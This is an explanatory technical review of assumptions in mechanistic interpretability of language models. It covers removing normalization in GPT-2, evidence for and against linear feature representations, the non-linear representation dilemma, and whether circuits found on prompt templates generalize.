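They replaced σ in each normalization step with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they removed one step at a time and trained the model briefly after each removal. They first removed the normalization before the MLP layers, then the normalization of the inputs to the queries and keys, then that of the inputs to the values, and finally the normalization before the unembedding. They also added a penalty during training to make σ more similar across positions.

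The control models had the same amount of extra training but kept their normalization. The table gives the average loss on the Pile, a large public text dataset, excluding sequences with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Extra training, normalization kept | Extra training, normalization removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
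| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models with normalization removed performed worse than the original models by between 0.03 and 0.1. Some of that difference comes from the extra training itself, since they performed only about 0.01 to 0.06 worse than the control models.

In the small model without normalization, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to 0%. This was guaranteed because removing normalization makes the last step linear and the two formulas identical.

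A more surprising result was that normalization can make attribution patching badly inaccurate. This method, which Nanda introduced, estimates the results of activation patching without rerunning the model for every patch. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each activation by the change that the patch would make. If we again replace r = (3, 1, −1, −3) with −r, the logit drops from 3.58 to −3.58. But making r slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the normalized vector, so the gradient along r is zero and attribution patching predicts no change.

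Nanda therefore blamed normalization for much of the method's poor performance on whole residual streams. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 indirect-object prompts, patching the stream before each block of GPT-2 small. Removing normalization did not help; the average improvement across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). Other non-linearities, such as the attention softmax, are probably enough on their own to make the estimates inaccurate.

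The confidence neurons, by contrast, stopped working. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the three strongest increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalization. Ablation also had a weaker effect on the control model, so the extra training explains part of the change. The model without normalization was overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

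### Does a model that can do without normalization make little use of it?

Heimersheim inferred from the small loss that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". This doesn't follow, because a model that learns to work with a frozen scale may have relied on a varying one before.

The retrained models work differently from the originals. In the original GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than at other positions. Without normalization, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token also falls, from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in the retrained model may therefore differ from the one in the original, and Heimersheim says it is unknown whether such findings transfer.

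Heimersheim also notes in a footnote that GPT-2 does not work at all with a fixed scale before the extra training. This fixed scale is a stronger simplification than the one in an attribution graph, because it uses one average for all inputs instead of the value recorded on each prompt. Still, the failure shows that the original model depends on the scale varying.

Average loss is also a weak test for a mechanism that matters mainly when the model is confidently wrong. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Almost all of the increase in average loss came from a very small number of sequences containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data, on which the model was extremely overconfident.

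*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) avoided that failure by fading normalization out gradually instead of removing it step by step. Its version of GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile with all normalization removed, and 2.53 with only the final normalization step kept.

They also found a reason to treat the final normalization separately. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token first can reduce its training loss just by making the final vector longer, which increases every gap between logits. In their experiments, the logits grew rapidly unless they added a penalty to keep the scale stable. With the final normalization, a longer vector makes no difference, so the model has to regulate its confidence in another way, such as writing to directions that the unembedding ignores.

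The published claim has become more cautious too. In 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models don't need it at inference to perform comparably, which fits the evidence much better. The accompanying slides list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

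For the final normalization, researchers can largely avoid the problem by recomputing the scale after removing a component, which takes almost no computing power. Doing this inside an attribution graph is harder because the contributions of different features would no longer be additive.

### Newer models with RMSNorm

The evidence that models can do without RMSNorm comes from much smaller models. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters on short children's stories. Removing every RMSNorm step except the last raised their loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. The researchers caution that this may not hold for models with billions of parameters, which can have extreme activations that small ones lack.

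Some newer models also put normalization in a different place, which can invalidate an analysis designed for GPT-2. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 apply RMSNorm to the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a standard calculation of each head's contribution skips this step, so the contributions add up to 3.05 times the true total. Multiplying each contribution by the gain recorded at that token brings the ratio to 0.9999. Llama 3.1 normalizes only the inputs to its layers, so it doesn't need this correction.

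The corrected contributions add up properly for the recorded prompt, but the gain is still frozen, even though it depends on all the heads in the layer together. Removing one head would therefore rescale the others. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends rejecting any reconstruction below 0.90 or above 1.10, since a check with only a lower limit would accept a reconstruction of 3.05.

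Other researchers ignore the problem. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which traces the answers of a vision-language model back to parts of an image, calls normalization a linear operation and applies it to each contribution separately. That is valid only if every contribution is divided by the same fixed scale. Another option is to train small models without RMSNorm, which *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) describes as standard practice in mechanistic interpretability. The paper reports the same general patterns with RMSNorm restored, but smaller differences between architectures.

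Normalization may do more in some newer architectures than it does in GPT-2. In a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, it controls how strongly the block responds to its input. According to *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026), the block becomes less sensitive as the activations grow. If the normalization scale were frozen, the block's sensitivity would not depend on the size of the activations.

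A similar effect occurs inside the heads of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, two designs that keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) splits the output of such a head into a part b, which always lies along the same line, and a part r, which carries the content. RMSNorm divides both by a quantity proportional to √(‖b‖² + ‖r‖²). If r has length 1 and b grows from length 3 to 6, the content in the normalized output shrinks by almost half, although r hasn't changed. An analysis with a frozen scale would count b only as a fixed contribution to the output and miss that b also controls how much of the content gets through.

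## Assuming that features are straight directions

Dividing the residual stream by its scale changes the length of the vector but not its direction. This suits most circuit analyses, because they treat each feature as a direction. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis, and it combines three claims about the vector x at one token position:

1. Each feature f has one fixed direction, d_f.
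2. The feature's strength, a_f, is the length of its contribution along that direction.
3. The contributions of different features add up, so x = b + Σ_f a_f d_f, where b is a constant.

For example, a "Texas" feature at strength 2 and a "capital" feature at strength 1 would contribute 2d_Texas + d_capital.

In a July 2024 note from Anthropic, Olah considers the other two claims much deeper than the first. He expects that researchers could adapt most interpretability work with little change if some features need several dimensions. But if features don't scale and add, he thinks researchers must reconsider even what a model's weights mean.

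Circuit analyses differ in how much of the hypothesis they need. Direct logit attribution needs none of it, because it adds up the outputs of heads and layers, whatever those outputs represent. An attribution graph needs all three claims to hold for its nodes to represent the model's own features, because each edge multiplies one strength by one fixed vector. QK attribution could work without the first claim, because the term for a pair of two-dimensional features would become a small matrix instead of a number.

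The hypothesis also has a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak one, in which some are. Lewis Smith drew this distinction in the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that one counterexample refutes the strong version, but nothing clearly refutes the weak one, since its defenders can always say that the counterexample isn't one of the features the hypothesis covers.

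### What the evidence leaves open

The architecture gives some reason to expect linear features. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and every head and neuron starts by applying a linear map to it, so they can easily read a feature that has its own direction. But the architecture only guarantees that the outputs of components add up. An MLP layer can compute a complicated function before adding its output, and it doesn't have to give each feature a separate direction.

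*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store in linearly readable form can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so lack of space is not a strong objection to treating features as straight directions. However, the next layer has only one linear readout per neuron, so it must do more than extract features one at a time.

Much of the experimental support comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. The survey describes a model trained on games of Othello. Probes for whether a square held "my piece" or "your piece" were right 99% of the time, but probes for whether it held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. The second result alone might have suggested a non-linear code, so the conclusion depended on guessing the right feature. Even a perfect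 probe shows only that a linear map can extract the information, and the model may never use it.

Steering gives evidence that a model uses a feature. When Anthropic researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote about the bridge. However, neither steering nor probing settles whether features are one-dimensional. Olah notes that every point on a curved feature has its own direction from the origin, so a test for one property chosen in advance can succeed even if that property is a single point on a curve.

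Success also varies between features. In two models covered by the survey, a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive, and such maps worked mainly for pairs that often appeared together in the training data. Theory doesn't explain these failures, because the main proofs that training favours linear features apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers.

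### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to exclude reducible features, which are combinations of simpler ones. They define a feature as reducible if a rotation can split it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, like two breeds of dog.

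"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped similar sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster for irreducibility. The clusters for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In each, the activations formed a circle in calendar order.

To see whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the 49 day problems and 143 of the 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

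With the days numbered 0 to 6, day α is at the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on the circle. Engels and colleagues moved the model's activation to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore contains nearly all the information about the starting day that the model uses.

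A single direction in this plane can't identify the day. With Monday at 0, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A sparse dictionary can avoid this problem by learning a feature for each day, but the list of features would not show that "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day, so the 49 sums could look like 49 separate rules.

A circle alone, like the one formed by the months, is weak evidence against the hypothesis that features are one-dimensional. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can appear when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers this kind of geometry from small sets of sparse features, including a set of twelve for the months.

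It is also unclear whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far as the time of day did.

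They then had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activation around the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but pushing it out of the circle's plane changed the hour by one or two. When they moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. The days seem to be seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Seven features may describe them well after all, although we still need to explain how the model gets from one day to another in the calendar sums.

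### Storing order as magnitude

The circle conflicts only with the first claim. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoding that conflicts with the second. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30.

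The smallest networks seem to store each token along the same direction wherever it occurs, and to record its place in the sequence by its size. In a simplified version, the sequence "b c a" becomes

b + 0.1c + 0.01a

The network outputs b because it is largest, then receives b as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves c as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

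They tested three accounts by trying to change one or more stored tokens without disturbing the others. The table gives the share of attempts that produced exactly the intended sequence, for networks with different numbers of memory dimensions.

| Assumed code | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
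| Magnitude | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

A search for directions in the 64-dimensional network could find one for token c but none for "c in second place". Both linear and non-linear probes failed to decode the whole sequence at once. Yet the network repeated 97% of sequences correctly, so it had stored the information.

This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, but it gives little reason to expect onion codes in language models. The code suits a task in which the network reads items back in order, and larger networks learned linear subspaces instead. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes too, because transformers also store many features in limited space, but the researchers did not test this.

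In the last column of the table, interventions based on the magnitude account work 94% of the time, even in networks that have a separate linear subspace for each position. Changing a network's output as intended therefore doesn't show that the account behind the intervention describes how the network works.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case in a large language model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

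When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the current count with another inside this six-dimensional space was enough to change where the model broke the line. A researcher looking for a single "character count" direction could reasonably have stopped before finding the curve, because a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect).

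The extra dimensions help attention heads compare the count with the line width. If both were lengths along a single direction, a head could only multiply them, and the product doesn't measure how much room is left. A count of 40 and a width of 50 would give 2,000 with 10 characters left, while a count of 50 and a width of 80 would give 4,000 with 30 left. With curves, a head can rotate one to line up with the other at a small offset, so that its attention score peaks just before the line is full. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets. One of them alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

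A curve also leaves more room between neighbouring counts. Spacing 150 values far enough apart on a straight line would require some very long vectors, and normalization would then shrink the differences between them.

Sparse features did better than the probe. Ten of them cover the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with about two active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues found the mechanism by starting from such features in an attribution graph, and they regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Describing the mechanism with features alone splits one operation into many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar features in open models, but automatically generated labels often failed to describe their role in counting.

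The third claim holds up well here. Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. It adds the two vectors, and a flat boundary separates the sums where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why it would be a mistake to respond to these cases by allowing features of any shape. The paper examines causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The test adds a step to activation patching. Researchers first apply an invertible function, the alignment map, to a hidden layer's activations on both inputs. Some of the resulting coordinates are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. Researchers patch only those coordinates,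 undo the map, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output when that variable is swapped in the same way.

Most researchers use a linear alignment map, usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Suppose that matching outputs are enough to show that the network implements the algorithm, and that any invertible map is acceptable. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five conditions:

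- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be assigned to the network's layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition matters most. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it, and produce an activation that gives the required output. The map is then doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition if rounding is ignored, and the third seems to hold in practice.

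Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. On a task of deciding whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, linear maps worked much worse in a small network's third layer than in its first two. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network computes each comparison. The non-linear maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

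The researchers then tested the indirect-object task, using an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the two names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialized Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A model with random weights can't identify who received the drink, so even a perfect match evidently doesn't prove that a model can. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

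One reply is that the theorem only guarantees that a map exists, and a good explanation should also work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names it had not seen in training, it failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which showed that loose rules for matching physical states to computational ones would let almost anything count as a computer. They too look to generalization and prediction for an answer. This is a good reply, but the new cases have to be different enough, because the same maps did generalize to unseen sentences with familiar names, even in random models.

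Keeping the maps linear is a simpler defence, and the results on random models support it. But a method that assumes linear features can't show that features are linear, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their own leaning towards the hypothesis. The danger comes from the map's flexibility, and Csordás and colleagues' work suggests that this can be limited without making the map linear. Their magnitude code is non-linear, but they specified its form in advance and left only token vectors and scaling factors to learn.

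### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter has since weakened the case for relying on linearity alone. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

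Suppose the neuron's activation is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the coordinate along the verb direction is 1 for singular and −1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then has the coordinates (−3, 1), and the version with "woman" has (3, 1). If a researcher replaces only the first vector's component along (1, −1) with the second's, the first vector becomes (0, −2), and the model continues with "are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb, but the model doesn't follow that rule.

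The researchers used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such parasite features in real language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### What should replace the assumption

Engels and colleagues propose that features still add but can have more than one dimension. They treat an activation as a sum of many sparse features, each in its own small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. This allows for circles and the character-count curve. It may still be too narrow, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* finds features that encode a coordinate by their position along a direction. Doubling such an activation would change the value it represents, but under the second claim, it should only make the same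 feature stronger.

Other proposals concern how researchers state the hypothesis. The survey by Lee and colleagues recommends a separate claim for each feature, specifying the model, the layer, the data, and whether the model uses the feature or only contains it in linear form. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that researchers should specify which representations they count as the same, for instance whether rotating all the activations makes a difference. Otherwise, two studies can appear to confirm the same hypothesis when they tested different ones.

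Small linear subspaces seem the best default for circuit analysis. They can contain the known curved features of language models, and they exclude the non-linear maps that can find an algorithm in random weights. They would miss an onion code, so when a model performs a task well and no subspace explains how, a researcher has good reason to try a specific non-linear hypothesis. If an explanation holds up, the researcher should also test it on a randomly initialized model, where it should fail, and on inputs unlike those used to find it.

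## Restricting the inputs on which a circuit is studied

Researchers usually look for a circuit on prompts that follow a few sentence patterns, such as the one in the sentences about Mary and John. When they call the result "the indirect-object circuit", they assume that the model uses the same circuit however the task is posed.

### Why researchers use templates

A template is a sentence with slots that a program fills with names, objects or numbers to make hundreds of prompts. Each prompt usually has its own altered version for activation patching. In the year task, for example, the altered version changes only the start year, to one ending in 01, so patching identifies the parts of the model that carry information about the start year.

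Templates also let researchers average over prompts. If the last two digits of the start year are always the eighth token, a head's score at that position means the same thing on every prompt.

With matched prompts, however, a part that behaves identically on both versions gets a score of zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without it. In the year task, this could include any part that identifies "from the year ... to the year" as a span of time.

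Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers score every connection on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the smallest set of top-scoring connections that reproduces most of the behaviour. This always returns one circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others.

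To show how this can mislead, they searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition problems and half box questions. In a box question, the prompt lists the object in each box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The table gives faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than ablating everything.

| Circuit found on | Addition | Boxes |
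|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, and 98% of its connections also appear in one or both of the single-task circuits. The mixed circuit combines two mechanisms, but its faithfulness scores don't show this.

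### Simplified models that fit only familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues had raised concern about restricted inputs before these experiments, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on strings of balanced brackets that used 20 bracket types and nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, each of which must match the most recent bracket still open. The first layer computed how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used the depth to find the open bracket to match.

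The researchers simplified the second layer's keys and queries, either by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most or by replacing each with the nearest of a set of typical values. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training strings. When they kept four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose bracket structure had appeared in training.

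The original model was still almost always right on unfamiliar structures, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original often succeeded. Someone who studied only familiar strings would have underestimated what the original model had learned.

Another simplification, which didn't depend on the training strings, gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring token. It matched the original closely except on deeply nested strings, where it erred in the opposite direction, doing slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%.

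Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code, and reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time. This harmed predictions most when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single head, which behaved like an induction head, lowered agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other programming languages. The gap between Java and the other languages was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often guess from nearby text. There was no clear gap on Java with deeper nesting.

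They suggest that the simplified keys and queries kept coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones. A fine distinction may account for little of the variation in the training data and still be essential on harder inputs. They compare studying a model on limited data to research on the retina, which long relied on simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with bars and grids could not have revealed their function.

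These were small models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. But later studies have found similar problems with whole circuits in pretrained language models.

### Does a circuit work on other versions of its task?

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, which gave 136 pairs across three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

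Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. When only one transferred, one mechanism might contain the other, or the two might merely overlap. All nine pairs of sequence-copying variants transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs did.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They argue that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also trained models to have sparse connections, which might have made every template use the same circuit, but found no strong evidence that this helped enough.

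Some circuits still affect a model's answers when the problem is reworded. *RESCUE* (2026) identifies circuits behind recurring reasoning errors in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a circuit found with one wording also raised accuracy on rephrased problems for all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15.0 points in Qwen and 46.2 in Llama. This shows that the circuit contributes to the error under both wordings, but not that it contains everything involved.

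### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid averaging in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit by explaining one attention decision at a time, using a single run on a single prompt, without an altered version of the prompt.

Suppose a head at position d attends to position s. A standard matrix decomposition splits W_QK into pairs of directions u_k and v_k, each with a fixed strength σ_k, so the attention score becomes

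score = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Since x_d is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, each combination of a component and a direction makes its own contribution to the score. ACC++ then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the heads that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
2. For each one, estimate how much every contribution to x_d increases the attention weight on s.
3. Remove the contributions in order of importance, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend to s. Do the same for the attended position.
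4. Repeat the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals, until there are none left.

Because ACC++ measures the attention weight after the softmax, it accounts for competing tokens, which QK attribution leaves out. However, it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal, so the explanation stops at that layer.

Franco and colleagues traced indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts combined 15 wordings with two name orders, with the right answer appearing either first or second. They then grouped the circuits by how many connections and directions they shared.

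Both models had families of circuits instead of a single circuit. GPT-2 small had two, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. Pythia-160M had a larger number of small families, grouped by wording. The kind of input change that affects the circuit therefore depends on the model.

GPT-2's two families share many parts, including a name-mover head that receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to the marked name. When the right name comes first, this label can't apply, and the name mover uses more general cues about repeated structure.

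A language model wrote these labels. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2, and 31% in Gemma, had a label that reliably fitted their strongest examples better than it fitted random text. The evidence that the signals differ is therefore stronger than the evidence about what they mean.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studies a task with a fixed template. A model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

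The circuits differed from band to band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model processes rare words differently from other words.

To test this, they started with the connections that appeared in every condition and added those found in only one band. Specialized connections should help mainly on their own band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band.

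Makou and colleagues think that a model often has several routes for the same job. The search algorithm removes connections one by one and keeps whichever route is left, so a slight difference in the inputs can change which route it keeps. Repeated searches support this. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same band, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's prompts.

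To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different parts of the model. In these models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The frequency circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Still, someone who studied only common words would have found a circuit that fails on more than a quarter of the prompts with rarer words.

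How researchers test a circuit also affects their results, because a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. Many tests keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. A stricter test keeps only the selected connections. For the connections found in every condition, accuracy was 22 to 85 points higher on the lenient test than on the strict one.

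Makou et al. and Franco et al. both reject the idea that one search reveals *the* circuit for a task. Franco et al. take variation between circuits as evidence of different mechanisms, while Makou et al. find different circuits for what seems to be the same mechanism.

Much of this difference comes from what the studies varied. Reordering the names changes which cues identify the right answer, whereas changing how common the words are does not change the copying rule. The studies also compared circuits at different levels of detail. Makou and colleagues recorded which component feeds which, so two circuits could look identical in their analysis while carrying different signals. They say they did not test for specialization inside a component.

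They also point out that Franco and colleagues never tested whether a circuit from one family works on another family's prompts. The transfer tests by Rai and colleagues partly fill this gap, although they used different variants. Copying circuits transferred in every case, as Makou and colleagues would predict. For four of the 21 indirect-object pairs, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, so some of the variation in that task is probably real. By the same reasoning, the lack of overlap that Wu and colleagues found between the two groups of templates suggests, but does not prove, that the mechanisms differ.

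### Does a part play the same role at every position?

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand and specified where in the sentence each head matters. Automatic methods often add up a connection's scores over all token positions and then include the connection everywhere or nowhere, which assumes that it plays the same role throughout the prompt.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result from summing a connection's scores across positions. If a connection scores 5 at one position and −5 at another, the sum is zero, so the search discards it even though it matters a great deal at both. The search also ranks a connection that scores 1 at each of six positions above one that scores 5 at a single position, although the first one's effect is weak everywhere.

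They measured both errors on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they used a different sample of prompts. Adding up small effects instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6%.

Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores the links that attention makes between positions, by replacing a single query, key or value and estimating the effect on the answer. On the year task, the resulting circuits used orders of magnitude fewer connections than position-blind circuits and matched the model equally well. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a position-blind circuit has to include every chosen connection at all positions. But if the model doesn't use a connection at some of those positions, including it there makes the circuit less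 accurate.

Prompts of different lengths are harder to compare position by position, since the eighth token may be a year in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. A language model can choose the spans, but it did better when the researchers told it which tokens mattered to the model under study. It then separated the last two digits of the start year, as human researchers had, instead of putting all four digits in one span.

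The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so if the labels are "subject" and "indirect object", researchers must analyze the two name orders separately. Researchers who drop the assumption about positions therefore depend more on a fixed sentence structure.

Position also matters when the structure stays the same. In the box task, Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first item in the list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Makou and colleagues, who ignored position when selecting connections, acknowledge that this may have made their circuits seem more interchangeable than they are.

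### Left out on the template, needed off it

Studying a circuit on a single prompt template can hide how it behaves on other prompts, as happened with the indirect-object circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this circuit on prompts that repeat both names, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. The circuit is supposed to discard any repeated name, so its rule selects neither name on these prompts. The table shows how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John".

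| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with connections restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

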